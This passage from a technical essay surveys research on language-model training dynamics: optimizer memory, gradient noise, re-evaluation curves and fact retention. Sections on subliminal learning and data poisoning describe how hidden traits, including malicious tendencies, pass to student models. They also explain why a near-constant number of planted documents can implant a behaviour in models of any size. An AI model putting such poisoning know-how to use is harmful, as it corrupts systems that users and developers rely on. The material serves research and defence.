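*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a smaller example. Adding curated data in the last 10% of training produced the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then. When the learning rate had instead fallen gradually along a cosine curve, the same data made the score slightly worse. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt, but they had not yet tested this.

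### When the model itself moves

The model changes during training even when the mixture of text stays the same. Its internal features develop, and a weight that serves one function early in training may serve another later. An update that was helpful at the time may become useless or harmful once the rest of the network has changed.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) studied this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They extended the test from *Straight to Zero*, which plots a finished model's loss on its training batches in their original order. This re-evaluation curve would be flat if the model had retained every batch equally well. A dip means the model does unusually well on text from that part of the run.

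They analysed 600 of these curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For the basic curves, they drew all the batches at random from the same mixture, so early batches were no harder or easier than late ones. Even so, the finished models usually did no better on early batches than on text they had never seen.

Weight decay shrinks the direct contribution of old updates, but this explains only part of the effect. In a run whose learning rate rose and fell several times, the early dips were shallower than the moving-average formula predicted. Bergsma and colleagues got much better predictions by multiplying the square root of an update's share of the final weights by the mth power of the fraction of training complete when the update occurred. If m were 2, for example, a batch from halfway through the run would produce only a quarter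 of the dip that its share alone implies.

A rule for m fitted on the smallest models predicted the shapes of the curves for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, with a correlation of about 98%. Early batches lost influence faster when the averaging window was shorter, and somewhat faster when the model trained on more tokens per parameter. Constant learning rates gave the highest values of m.

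The clearest evidence that changes in the model itself matter comes from two 3.9-billion-parameter models. Both trained on the same data with the same batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule, so the moving-average formula gave their updates identical shares. One started from random weights and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve followed the shares closely. The model that started from random weights did much worse on its early batches than the shares implied, presumably because it had changed far more since seeing them.

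Bergsma and colleagues call their explanation minimizer drift, where "drift" means that the target moves, not that the parameters move towards it. Each batch has its own loss surface, and an update moves the parameters towards a nearby low point on that surface. As other batches move the parameters elsewhere, the original batch's nearest low point can change. The weights still contain the old update, but it may now point away from the new low point.

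A simple bowl-shaped model of the loss illustrates this. In it, a factor r relates the batch's low point at the time of the update to its low point at the end of training. If r is 1, the update still points at the right place. If r is negative, the update points the wrong way, and giving it a large share in the final weights raises the loss on that batch. The model assumes that each batch's curvature stays fixed, and the power-law formula for m is fitted to the data rather than derived from the theory.

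A faint but steady signal could still accumulate even though the early part of a curve is flat. Every batch carries the signal, so learning it would lower the loss on early, late and unseen text alike, leaving no dip in the curve. These curves show the fading of whatever was specific to the early batches, which is mostly noise for the accumulation argument.

Other experiments in the same paper show that what a model learns can fade if the relevant text appears in only one part of the run. The team trained ten 610-million-parameter models, each with 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Loss on new code was lowest when this text occupied the part where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for the text was just before the drop. The position of training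 text can therefore affect how well a model predicts new text, as well as how well it remembers old text. A signal present in every batch is less tied to position because later batches keep renewing it.

Even when a push is renewed, the old and new pushes may not add up. Suppose the direction that removes an inefficiency turns gradually as the network changes, so that the cosine of the angle between two pushes k steps apart is e^(−k/W). When T is much larger than W, the total movement is about ηg√(2TW), which is √2 times the random-sign result. With T = 10⁶ and W = 10⁴, the parameters move about one-seventh as far as they would under a steady push of the same strength.

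Training steps can all be useful even when they add up to a shorter total movement. If the path to the efficient version bends, the gradient has to change direction for the model to follow it, and each small step still lowers the loss by about ηg². Earlier steps are wasted only if changes elsewhere in the network stop them from helping. Re-evaluation curves cannot distinguish these cases when every batch shares the signal.

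### Shuffled and sorted data

Developers can choose how much of the variation in their data appears as noise and how much as a temporary push. Suppose half the documents give a parameter a slope of +10⁻³ and half give it −10⁻³. Each minibatch contains 4,096 documents, and the run lasts a million steps. If the developers shuffle the documents, the slopes nearly cancel within every minibatch, and the total movement divided by the learning rate is typically about 0.016.

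If all the positive documents come first instead, the movement reaches 500 halfway through the run before the second half reverses it. The parameters return to where they started if the loss is perfectly flat in that direction. Curvature or weight decay makes the second half count for more, so the parameters end up displaced in its direction. Shuffling therefore turns a large systematic push into a small amount of noise, but only within each stage of training, so it doesn't remove the effect of changing the mixture between stages.

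In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text samples in different orders. One order was random. The others sorted the samples by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 300 billion tokens, although the largest used only the random and verb-based orders.

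In models with up to 70 million parameters, randomly ordered data tended to produce a higher gradient noise scale than sorted data, especially late in training. The difference was smaller and less consistent at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that sorting delays the samples with the most variable gradients, but they did not measure that variance directly.

A lower noise scale doesn't necessarily help a faint signal. Sorting can reduce the variation among samples at any one point in training by grouping similar samples, but the differences between groups then appear as slow changes in the average gradient. In this study, sorting also changed the mix of text sources over time. The word-frequency order put more code early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more web pages late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the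 changing mix.

The order changed the finished models, even though they had all seen the same samples. Averaged over the sizes up to 410 million parameters, the verb-based order raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points. The word-frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-based order in a small model removed much of its accuracy advantage. If each sample always gave the same push and the weights kept every push in full, the order would make no difference. But the gain in question grammar was largest in the smallest models and had disappeared at 410 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about order effects in a frontier model.

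## Does real training follow the weak signal or the noise?

A loss gap of a millionth of a nat is too small to track in a real run, but optimization researchers have tested the broader idea that training follows the consistent part of the gradient and averages out the rest. They have changed the noise partway through a run, removed parts of the gradient, and given optimizers a longer memory of past gradients.

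### Changing the noise partway through

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways noise might affect training. Noise might send a run down a different path from a quieter one. Or it might only change how efficiently training progresses, with both runs following what the paper calls the golden path, the route of gradient descent without noise, and the noisier run fluctuating more around it.

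They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m (5 million small synthetic images) and ImageNet, and trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. They compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, so the runs with larger batches also saw more data. When the models saw fresh data throughout, larger batches consistently gave a lower loss at a given step. (The ImageNet runs only approximated fresh data, by making ten passes over randomly altered images.) When the models repeated a small dataset, such as 100 million tokens of web text, the runs with larger batches, which had less noise, led at first, but the noisier runs eventually overtook them.

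A lower loss could mean that the less noisy run had taken a better path, so Vyas and colleagues also changed the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2-small for 2,880 steps on minibatches of 64 sequences, then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply, then closely followed the curve of a model that had used 512 sequences from the start, but shifted to the right. The noisy run had therefore been following the same path, only more slowly. When they switched from 512 to 64 instead, the loss jumped and then followed the noisier run's curve.

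Two models with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues measured how much the models' probabilities differed on the same text. After the switch to larger batches, the model differed from a low-noise model with the same loss about as much as two low-noise models with different random seeds differ from each other. A model whose training stayed noisy differed more from the low-noise model.

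The runs on CIFAR-5m rejoined the low-noise curve with no shift, possibly because of their optimizer. They used SGD with momentum, while the other two sets of runs used Adam or AdamW. Unlike plain SGD, Adam and AdamW take smaller steps along the signal when gradients are noisier. If noise dominates, cutting the batch size by a factor of eight makes gradients about 2.8 times larger, so Adam moves along the signal about 2.8 times more slowly.

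Vyas and colleagues also prove that, for plain SGD on a bowl-shaped loss, the average position over many runs follows exactly the same path as gradient descent without noise. The expected loss is the loss on that path plus a term proportional to the noise variance, so more noise never lowers the expected loss.

This describes the average of many runs, but a developer has only one. A single run can end up far from the average position, like the walker with a slight lean. The theorem holds however faint the slope is, so it can't show that a single run has followed the slope.

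The theorem also assumes that the curvature and the noise are the same everywhere. When they vary, noise can produce a steady push towards wider valleys. The GPT-2-small experiments found no sign of this push in the loss or the predictions when the data were fresh, which is some evidence that it matters little in pre-training, where models see most text once. But the push could be too weak to show up in these comparisons and still be stronger than the push from a signal worth a millionth of a nat.

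The comparisons are too coarse for that in two ways. First, even with the larger minibatches, the full 4,800 steps of the GPT-2-small experiment cover only about 5 billion tokens. Over that many tokens, a loss gap of a millionth of a nat would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 if the spread s is 0.1, and 0.09 if s is 0.8. Second, predictions were judged against the difference between two random seeds, which is large and could easily hide a small systematic difference between noisy and quiet runs.

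Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to loss and predictions. They say its simplest version fails for weights, since very different weights can give the same predictions. They also say the claim fails when training repeats its data, where noise can determine which solution a run reaches. A developer who repeats a small set of high-quality text many times is closer to that case.

### Large gradients that make little progress

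If training follows the consistent part of the gradient, how much of the gradient is consistent? Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply. In a classifier, there are about as many of these directions as there are classes. This seemed to suggest that most of the learning happened there too, which would leave little role for a weak signal in any of the millions of flatter directions.

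Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this on three small networks, which classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. They trained each network with ordinary SGD until over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp directions, then continued training two copies. One copy kept only the part of each update in the sharp directions, which they recalculated at every step, and the other kept only the rest.

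The copy restricted to the sharp directions stopped improving, and its loss slowly rose over a long run. The other copy's loss fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of each update had been removed. Training was not nearly finished when the updates changed, so that cannot explain the results. At that point, the photograph classifier was right only 53% of the time, and the review classifier 69%.

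Song and colleagues explain the result with a narrow valley that slopes gently downwards. In their example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), where x is the distance from the centre of the valley and y is the distance left to travel along it. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope across the valley is 10 and the slope along it is 0.5, so nearly all the gradient points across. But moving to the centre would lower the loss by only 0.05, and the next noisy step would undo much of that. Moving to the end of the valley would lower the loss by 0.125, and that gain would last.

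A further experiment checked whether noise was responsible by switching the digit classifier from SGD to gradient descent on all the data at once. The gradient left the sharp directions almost immediately, and the opposite switch moved it into them just as quickly. At high learning rates, though, full-data gradient descent also has most of its gradient in the sharp directions, because the steps are long enough to bounce from one wall of the valley to the other. Updates confined to those directions failed in that case too.

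This is good evidence that training can accumulate a small, steady part of the gradient while a much larger part contributes almost nothing. The small part was still far stronger than the signal in our running example. It combined the gradient's components along all but two or ten directions, and it produced nearly all the remaining progress. The datasets also had only 1,000 or 5,000 examples, so the networks saw the same examples repeatedly.

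Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out which step sizes produce the effect when the loss is a bowl with many dimensions. We can see the main idea in a single direction with slope g and curvature h. The average change in the loss from one step of SGD is

−ηg² + ½η²h(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from following the slope, and the second is the cost of overshooting and of noise. The step lowers the loss on average only if

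η < (2/h) × g²/(g² + σ²/B)

Without noise, the limit is 2/h, the usual condition for stability. Noise lowers the limit to 2/h multiplied by the signal's share of the squared gradient. The limit is low in a sharp direction near the centre of the valley, because h is large and the slope is small compared with the noise. It can be much higher in a flat direction, where h is small.

Deng and colleagues prove that when the sharp directions are curved enough relative to the flat ones, some step sizes fall between the two limits. At these step sizes, updates in the sharp directions raise the loss on average and updates in the flat directions lower it. They also show that in a run with a constant step size that starts far from the bottom, the gradient first moves out of the sharp directions, then returns to them and stays mostly there. A very low share of the gradient in the flat directions is therefore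 normal late in training and doesn't mean that learning there has stopped.

For our loss gap of a millionth of a nat, with s = 0.1, a distance of 1 and K2-Horizon's batch size, the signal makes up only about 0.3% of the squared gradient along the path. But a bowl of that depth and width has a curvature of only two millionths, so the limit on the learning rate is over 3,000. Even if other text made the curvature a thousand times greater, the limit would be about 3, well above the learning rate of 0.1 in the earlier example. An average step would therefore still make a tiny amount of progress at the start.

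Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, used the division between sharp and flat directions to speed up training. They first trained a transformer with 2 million parameters for 4,000 steps, then scaled its updates in the two sets of directions separately. Larger updates in the sharp directions caused spikes in the loss but hardly changed how fast the model trained overall. Tripling the updates in the flat directions made training much faster, but tripling the whole update made it diverge.

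Their method estimates the sharp directions from recent updates, which vary most in those directions, then shrinks the updates there and enlarges the others. It roughly halved the training needed for language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters, compared with AdamW. Ordinary optimizers already do something similar. Song and colleagues measured how far each method moved a small transformer for a given gradient, averaged over its first 1,000 steps:

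| Method | Effective learning rate, sharp directions | Effective learning rate, flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

These averages hide large changes from step to step, and the measurements used all the data at once, so they had no minibatch noise. They still suggest that calculations for plain gradient descent underestimate how far weights can move along a flat direction with a weak gradient. As before, larger steps help training reach the efficient version sooner but don't raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

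All of this assumes there is a slope to follow. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) analyses problems in which the right answer depends on only a few hidden features of the input. The average gradient is negligible until the network's weights line up with those features. Before that, noise dominates the updates, and SGD behaves roughly like a random walk. If SGD has to find the start of the slope this way, extra steps help only by giving it more chances to get there.

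### Giving the optimizer a longer memory

A third kind of experiment tests how long a gradient stays useful. Adam normally keeps a running average of gradients, with about half the weight on the last six. If the gradient's direction changed completely every few hundred steps, averaging over thousands of steps would mix in outdated directions and should make training worse.

Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) report in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* that simply averaging gradients over more steps makes Adam perform worse. They attribute this to the loss of recent information, not to the age of the old gradients. Their optimizer, AdEMAMix, keeps Adam's short average and adds a second, much longer one. At their usual setting, the last 6,930 gradients carry half the weight in the long average, and gradients more than 23,000 steps old carry about a tenth.

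A language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained using a long average of past gradients on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. Pagliardini and colleagues conclude that gradients can stay relevant for tens of thousands of steps. This is surprising because the finished model usually retains little that is specific to its early batches, but old gradients may help through what many batches have in common. The comparison tests the long average as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the oldest gradients contribute.

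This memory covers less data than its step count suggests. In one set of runs by Pagliardini and colleagues, each minibatch contained about 66,000 tokens, so 6,930 steps covered roughly 460 million tokens. The largest K2-Horizon run processed that many tokens in 14 steps. If a long memory helps mainly by averaging out noise, a frontier run with huge minibatches may have less to gain. If it helps because the useful direction stays the same for thousands of steps, the benefit is more likely to carry over. Noise reduction is probably not the whole explanation, because Pagliardini and colleagues found that a long memory sped up progress in a winding valley with no noise.

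Like ordinary momentum, a longer average doesn't by itself make a faint signal easier to detect over a whole run. AdEMAMix also gives the long average several times the weight of the short one. Where the gradient is steady, this moves the parameters several times further but multiplies the accumulated noise by the same factor. In sharp directions, where the gradients keep changing sign, they mostly cancel out in the long average. The method therefore acts like a higher learning rate in directions where the gradient stays consistent.

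Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining*, applied the same idea to Muon, but used the long average only in flat directions. They treated the weakest 90% of directions in each weight matrix's momentum as flat. The long average put half its weight on about the last 700 steps, and the short one put half on the last 14. When they used the long average in the sharp directions instead, the loss rose substantially.

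On a model with 120 million parameters, simply adding the long average to Muon lowered the final loss by only 0.008 nats. It also made the weights grow, so each update became smaller relative to them. Zhu and colleagues therefore fixed the length of each weight matrix and let the model learn a separate overall scale. The combined method's final loss was 0.028 nats below Muon's, and 0.019 of that came from the long average.

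The gains were similar across models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method also beat Muon on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the larger with 2.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the advantage grew as the training data increased from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. We would expect this if the long average speeds up slow progress along flat directions, since the most remains to be learned along those directions late in a run.

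Zhu and colleagues describe their method as noise reduction, and averaging over that many steps does give a much cleaner estimate of the gradient at any one moment. Their theory, which uses a simplified regression problem, explains the gain slightly differently. The long average raises both the signal and the lasting noise in flat directions by the same factor, so a developer can lower the overall learning rate without slowing progress there. The lower rate leaves less noise in the sharp directions. This supports the idea that training can move further along a faint direction, but not that the signal there becomes easier to distinguish from noise.

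### How long should the memory be?

Whether training follows the weak signal or the noise depends on how often the relevant text appears and how quickly the model changes. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies a simple memory that must learn many associations, some much rarer than others. In a minibatch of B examples, an association with frequency p appears about Bp times. When Bp is well below 1, most minibatches contain no information about it.

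Momentum partly makes up for this by carrying over information from earlier minibatches. If each step keeps a fraction β of the running average, an association's frequency varies as much in that average as it would in a single minibatch (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as large. That factor is 39 for β = 0.95 and about 2,000 for β = 0.999. But a longer average lags further behind the changing model, a trade-off that adaptive filters also face when conditions change.

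Chen and colleagues find that both problems are small when 1 − β is much larger than the learning rate η but much smaller than Bp. They therefore recommend a longer memory for rare directions that change slowly, and a shorter one where the model must adapt quickly. They warn that steadier individual updates may not reduce the wandering over a long run, because successive updates share noise from earlier gradients.

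Their paper also helps with a question that the one-direction calculation left open, which is whether Muon distorts a faint signal. Muon evens out the strength of each update across directions, so its average update need not point along the average gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that it nearly does when the gradient is very small compared with the noise and the noise is equally strong in every direction:

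average update ≈ (c/σ) × gradient

Here c depends only on the size of the matrix. In this case, on average, Muon moves like plain SGD with a different learning rate, so a weak gradient signal would accumulate in the usual way. In simulations with small matrices, the formula was typically off by about 3%.

The result doesn't transfer directly to frontier training. It leaves out momentum, and real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. The result also requires the whole gradient to be weaker than the noise, but frontier minibatches are probably large enough to make the gradient stronger than the noise.

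Chen and colleagues tried Zhu and colleagues' method on a 120-million-parameter language model. After 30,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.0097 with standard Muon and 2.9888 with the combination of short and long memory. The model with combined memory had the lower loss at all 138 comparable checkpoints. But checkpoints from the same run are not independent, and Chen and colleagues trained only one model with each method. They also did not test which part of the method was responsible for the difference.

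The difference of 0.0209 nats is still large compared with the variation late in the Muon run, where the average over the last ten checkpoints was only 0.0008 nats above the final value. It also agrees with the larger set of tests by Zhu and colleagues. But even 0.0008 nats is about 800 times the loss gap in our running example. A gain of 0.02 nats combines improvements along many directions, and it would look the same whether or not the weights had moved along the faintest of them.

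## Can faint or rare patterns in the data leave a lasting mark?

Two patterns in the training text can raise the average loss by the same amount in very different ways. One might add a millionth of a nat to the loss on every token, while the other adds one nat on one token in a million. In the signal-to-noise formula, they differ only in the spread s, but experiments with real models have found larger differences.

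### The same penalty on fewer tokens

Suppose the whole penalty falls on a fraction p of the tokens. To keep the average at δ, each of those tokens must have a penalty of δ/p. The average squared penalty is then p × (δ/p)², or δ²/p, and subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of δ²(1/p − 1). When p is small, concentrating the penalty therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of about δ/√p per token. If nothing else differed between the two versions of the model, the push would match the noise after about 1/p tokens, as in the earlier example of one token in a million.

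The table uses a loss gap of a millionth of a nat and K2-Horizon's minibatches of 33.6 million tokens.

| Share of tokens affected | Penalty on each (nats) | Added spread | Affected tokens per minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 33,600 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.001 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.003 | 3 |

A penalty of 10 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000, so the last row is close to a practical limit. Even there, concentrating the loss gap in fewer tokens adds little noise. If the two versions already differ by 0.1 nats on a typical token for other reasons, the total spread stays at almost exactly 0.1 nats. An affected token appears in nearly every minibatch, so the tokens behind a loss gap of this size can't be very rare in a frontier run.

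By contrast, a fact that appears once in a billion tokens adds only 10⁻⁸ nats to the average loss, even if it adds 10 nats of loss when it appears. About 30 minibatches pass between appearances, and training on other text during that time can undo what the model learned from the fact.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a pattern that human readers would miss. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the lists without seeing the instruction about owls. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

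*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, who first demonstrated the effect. According to the theorem, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher on average. The theorem covers only a single step, so it doesn't establish that these movements add up over a training run.

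Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how these faint signals add up. For each number list, they calculated what they call the preference gap, which is how much higher the list's log-probability is under the owl instruction than under neutral instructions. On lists that the teacher wrote, the average gap cannot be negative, because it equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's answers with the owl instruction and with neutral ones. This average is therefore what we call a loss gap, the extra loss that a model without the owl instruction has on the owl-lover's numbers.

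Liu and colleagues then defined a trait direction representing the difference between the owl instruction and the neutral ones. They split each update's movement along this direction into a part proportional to the preference gap and a remainder. Over a run, the first parts sum to S and the remainders sum to N, so the total drift is S + N. The student therefore drifts towards the trait whenever S is larger than the absolute value of N.

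This condition follows from addition. It describes a run after the fact and doesn't assume that the remainders are independent or average to zero. It therefore doesn't imply that their sum grows as the square root of the number of steps, or predict when the signal will outgrow it.

Liu and colleagues tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama for a tendency towards malicious answers as well as the preference for owls. Across 1,000 individual lists, the correlation between a list's preference gap and the movement it caused in one step was only 0.05 to 0.27. They also sorted lists into ten groups by preference gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

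Averaging could explain much of this increase. Each group had about 700 lists. If the effects of individual lists added up, a correlation of 0.05 between single lists would become nearly 0.8 between groups, close to the measured value. But a correlation of 0.27 would become about 0.99, and the measured value was 0.77. So the weak signals accumulated, but other influences also affected the total. The correlations are imprecise because each comparison had only ten students, and we can't tell from them whether drift grew in proportion to the number of steps.

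The signal was also uneven within each list. Lists averaged around 39 tokens, and the five most informative tokens in each accounted for about 70% of the preference gap, measured by absolute size. The signal in subliminal learning therefore falls somewhere between a faint one on every token and a strong one on a few.

To test whether the drift affects behaviour, Liu and colleagues added a penalty that held the student near its starting point along the trait direction. In Qwen, this cut the share of answers naming owls from 31% to 2%, compared with 1% before training, and barely affected performance on the number task. The penalty also cut malicious answers from 30% to 6%. But drift doesn't always change behaviour. Llama students drifted towards a preference for whales, yet only 0.6% of their answers named whales, about the same as before training.

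Results from a single point in training can also mislead. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters throughout fine-tuning and found that their preferences often rose sharply and then reversed. Preferences shifted even when the training data was generated without any particular preference, so an experiment needs a control group to distinguish a real signal from ordinary changes during training.

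### More lists or more passes?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many directions it can change in each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If the effect depended on LoRA, it would be poor evidence about pre-training, which changes every weight.

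Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at intermediate ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced a strong preference.

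In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with plain SGD. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA or an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction stating the model's name and role. The student named the wolf in 50% of answers with that prompt but only 13% without it, not far above the untrained model's 9%. A signal can therefore accumulate in a form that affects behaviour mainly in contexts resembling the training data.

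Feng and colleagues also compared new data with repeated data. Higher-rank students trained on 40 passes over 10,000 lists (about 6,000 steps) ended up with a weaker preference than those trained on two passes over 25,800 lists (about 780 steps). We would expect this if N in the signal-to-noise ratio counts distinct tokens, since repeating a small dataset also reinforces its accidental patterns.

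Feng and colleagues prefer an explanation based on simplicity. Memorizing lists one by one becomes more complicated with every new list, but learning the teacher's general habits doesn't. More data therefore favours learning the general habits, which include the preference. Their experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the statistical one. The preference also kept rising slowly over the 40 passes, so repetition had some effect.

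A rank-256 student barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but acquired it strongly once Feng and colleagues added a well-chosen amount of weight decay. This effect is harder to explain by averaging alone, because decay shortens the averaging window and so should weaken a faint signal. The decay settings they tried correspond to windows of 5 to 2,000 steps, in a run of about 450 steps. Decay may have helped by suppressing memorized details that competed with the shared pattern, and this benefit could outweigh the loss from a shorter window.

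How easily a student picks up the signal also depends on its relationship to the teacher. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data in Pythia models. They counted a run as successful if its student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, among successful runs |
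|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

In at least some models, a slight bias in how often the teacher chooses particular numbers can create a preference for an animal. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher chose each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Although this destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers, the lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in the OLMo models they tested.

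All these signals were strong by the standards of our running example. Liu and colleagues' students trained on up to 10,000 lists, or about 390,000 distinct tokens. Because the teacher wrote the text, its probabilities are exactly right for that text, as in the earlier case of a damaged copy of a good model. The signal therefore matches the noise after about 2/δ tokens, so the smallest loss gap a dataset of this size could reveal is about five millionths of a nat. The largest K2-Horizon run used nearly 40 million times as many tokens.

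### A count or a share?

An attacker can implant a behaviour in a model by planting documents in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of documents needed stayed nearly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The planted documents therefore made up a much smaller share of the largest models' training data.

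The formula for concentrated penalties helps explain this. The signal-to-noise ratio is (δ/s)√N. If almost all the spread comes from the affected tokens, s is about δ/√p, and the ratio becomes √(pN). This is the square root of the number of affected tokens, so adding clean text doesn't change it. If most of the spread came from the clean text instead, adding more clean text would make δ fall as 1/N while s stayed the same, and the ratio would fall as 1/√N.

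The finding suggests that ordinary text has little effect on the weights or internal features that a distinctive planted pattern uses. This is evidence that rare patterns can persist among a great deal of other text, but because each planted document carries a strong signal, it doesn't show whether very faint patterns can too.

### Facts that fade between appearances

Ordinary facts are more vulnerable to interference from other text. Chang, Park and colleagues wrote 120 passages about invented people, places and events, such as the fortieth government of Mars, for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed training partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into the normal data. In the main experiments, each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

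Each time a fact appeared, the probability the model gave it rose within a few steps, then fell as training continued on other text. The next appearance raised it again, usually from a slightly higher starting point, so the probability of a fact that appeared often enough increased over time despite the partial losses.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Each time the number of steps since the last appearance doubled, the model lost roughly the same additional share of its gain. The early forgetting probably happened because training on other text changed the same weights. Weight decay is too slow to explain it, since at ordinary settings it takes tens of thousands of steps to shrink an update substantially.

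Exact repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrase, but those gains also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each appearance of a fact had a larger immediate effect, but they expected the gain to disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. The larger batches in frontier runs may therefore help models retain rare facts.

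Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold. In their account, if a fact's appearances are so far apart that the model loses the whole gain from one before it sees the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. They estimated this threshold by extending the fitted forgetting curve until it reached zero. But if the model permanently kept even a thousandth of each gain, a thousand appearances would add up to one full gain. Testing whether such small remainders build up would require experiments with many more than ten appearances.

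A faint penalty on nearly every token is less exposed to this kind of forgetting, because every minibatch renews the push.

### When longer training does not help

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models learn facts that appear hundreds or thousands of times in the training data. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed these biographies with educational web pages. They then trained Pythia models from scratch on the mixture and had the models complete sentences about the invented people.

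A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10–25% of the text. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, which had to learn four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% but about 80% of the facts at 40%. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope between two points.

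Next, Gu and colleagues held the share at 20% and trained for much longer, on 512 billion tokens for the smaller model and 128 billion for the larger one. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger one's, but accuracy stayed near zero. As they lowered the share from 80%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in inverse proportion to the share. At lower shares, it grew exponentially or faster.

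They explain the jump by a model's limited storage capacity. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text, each fact appears with probability p within them, and the loss is in bits. Using one more bit of capacity to store biographical facts lowers the average loss by rp. Using it for web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r) times the drop in loss on web text. The best model uses each bit where it lowers the average loss most. If web text already has all the capacity and one more bit would still lower the average loss more there, the best model stores none of the biographical facts.

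Small changes in the mixture can therefore have large effects. Suppose a small amount of capacity lowers the loss by three units when the model uses it for web text and by two when it uses it for biographies. The best model ignores the biographies. If their facts become twice as frequent, using the capacity for biographies lowers the loss by four units, and the model should start storing them. Extra capacity helps less with web text as a model grows, so a larger model should learn rarer facts.

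Gu and colleagues used the way web-text loss falls with model size to predict that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact would be proportional to model size to the power −1.28. They measured an exponent of −1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

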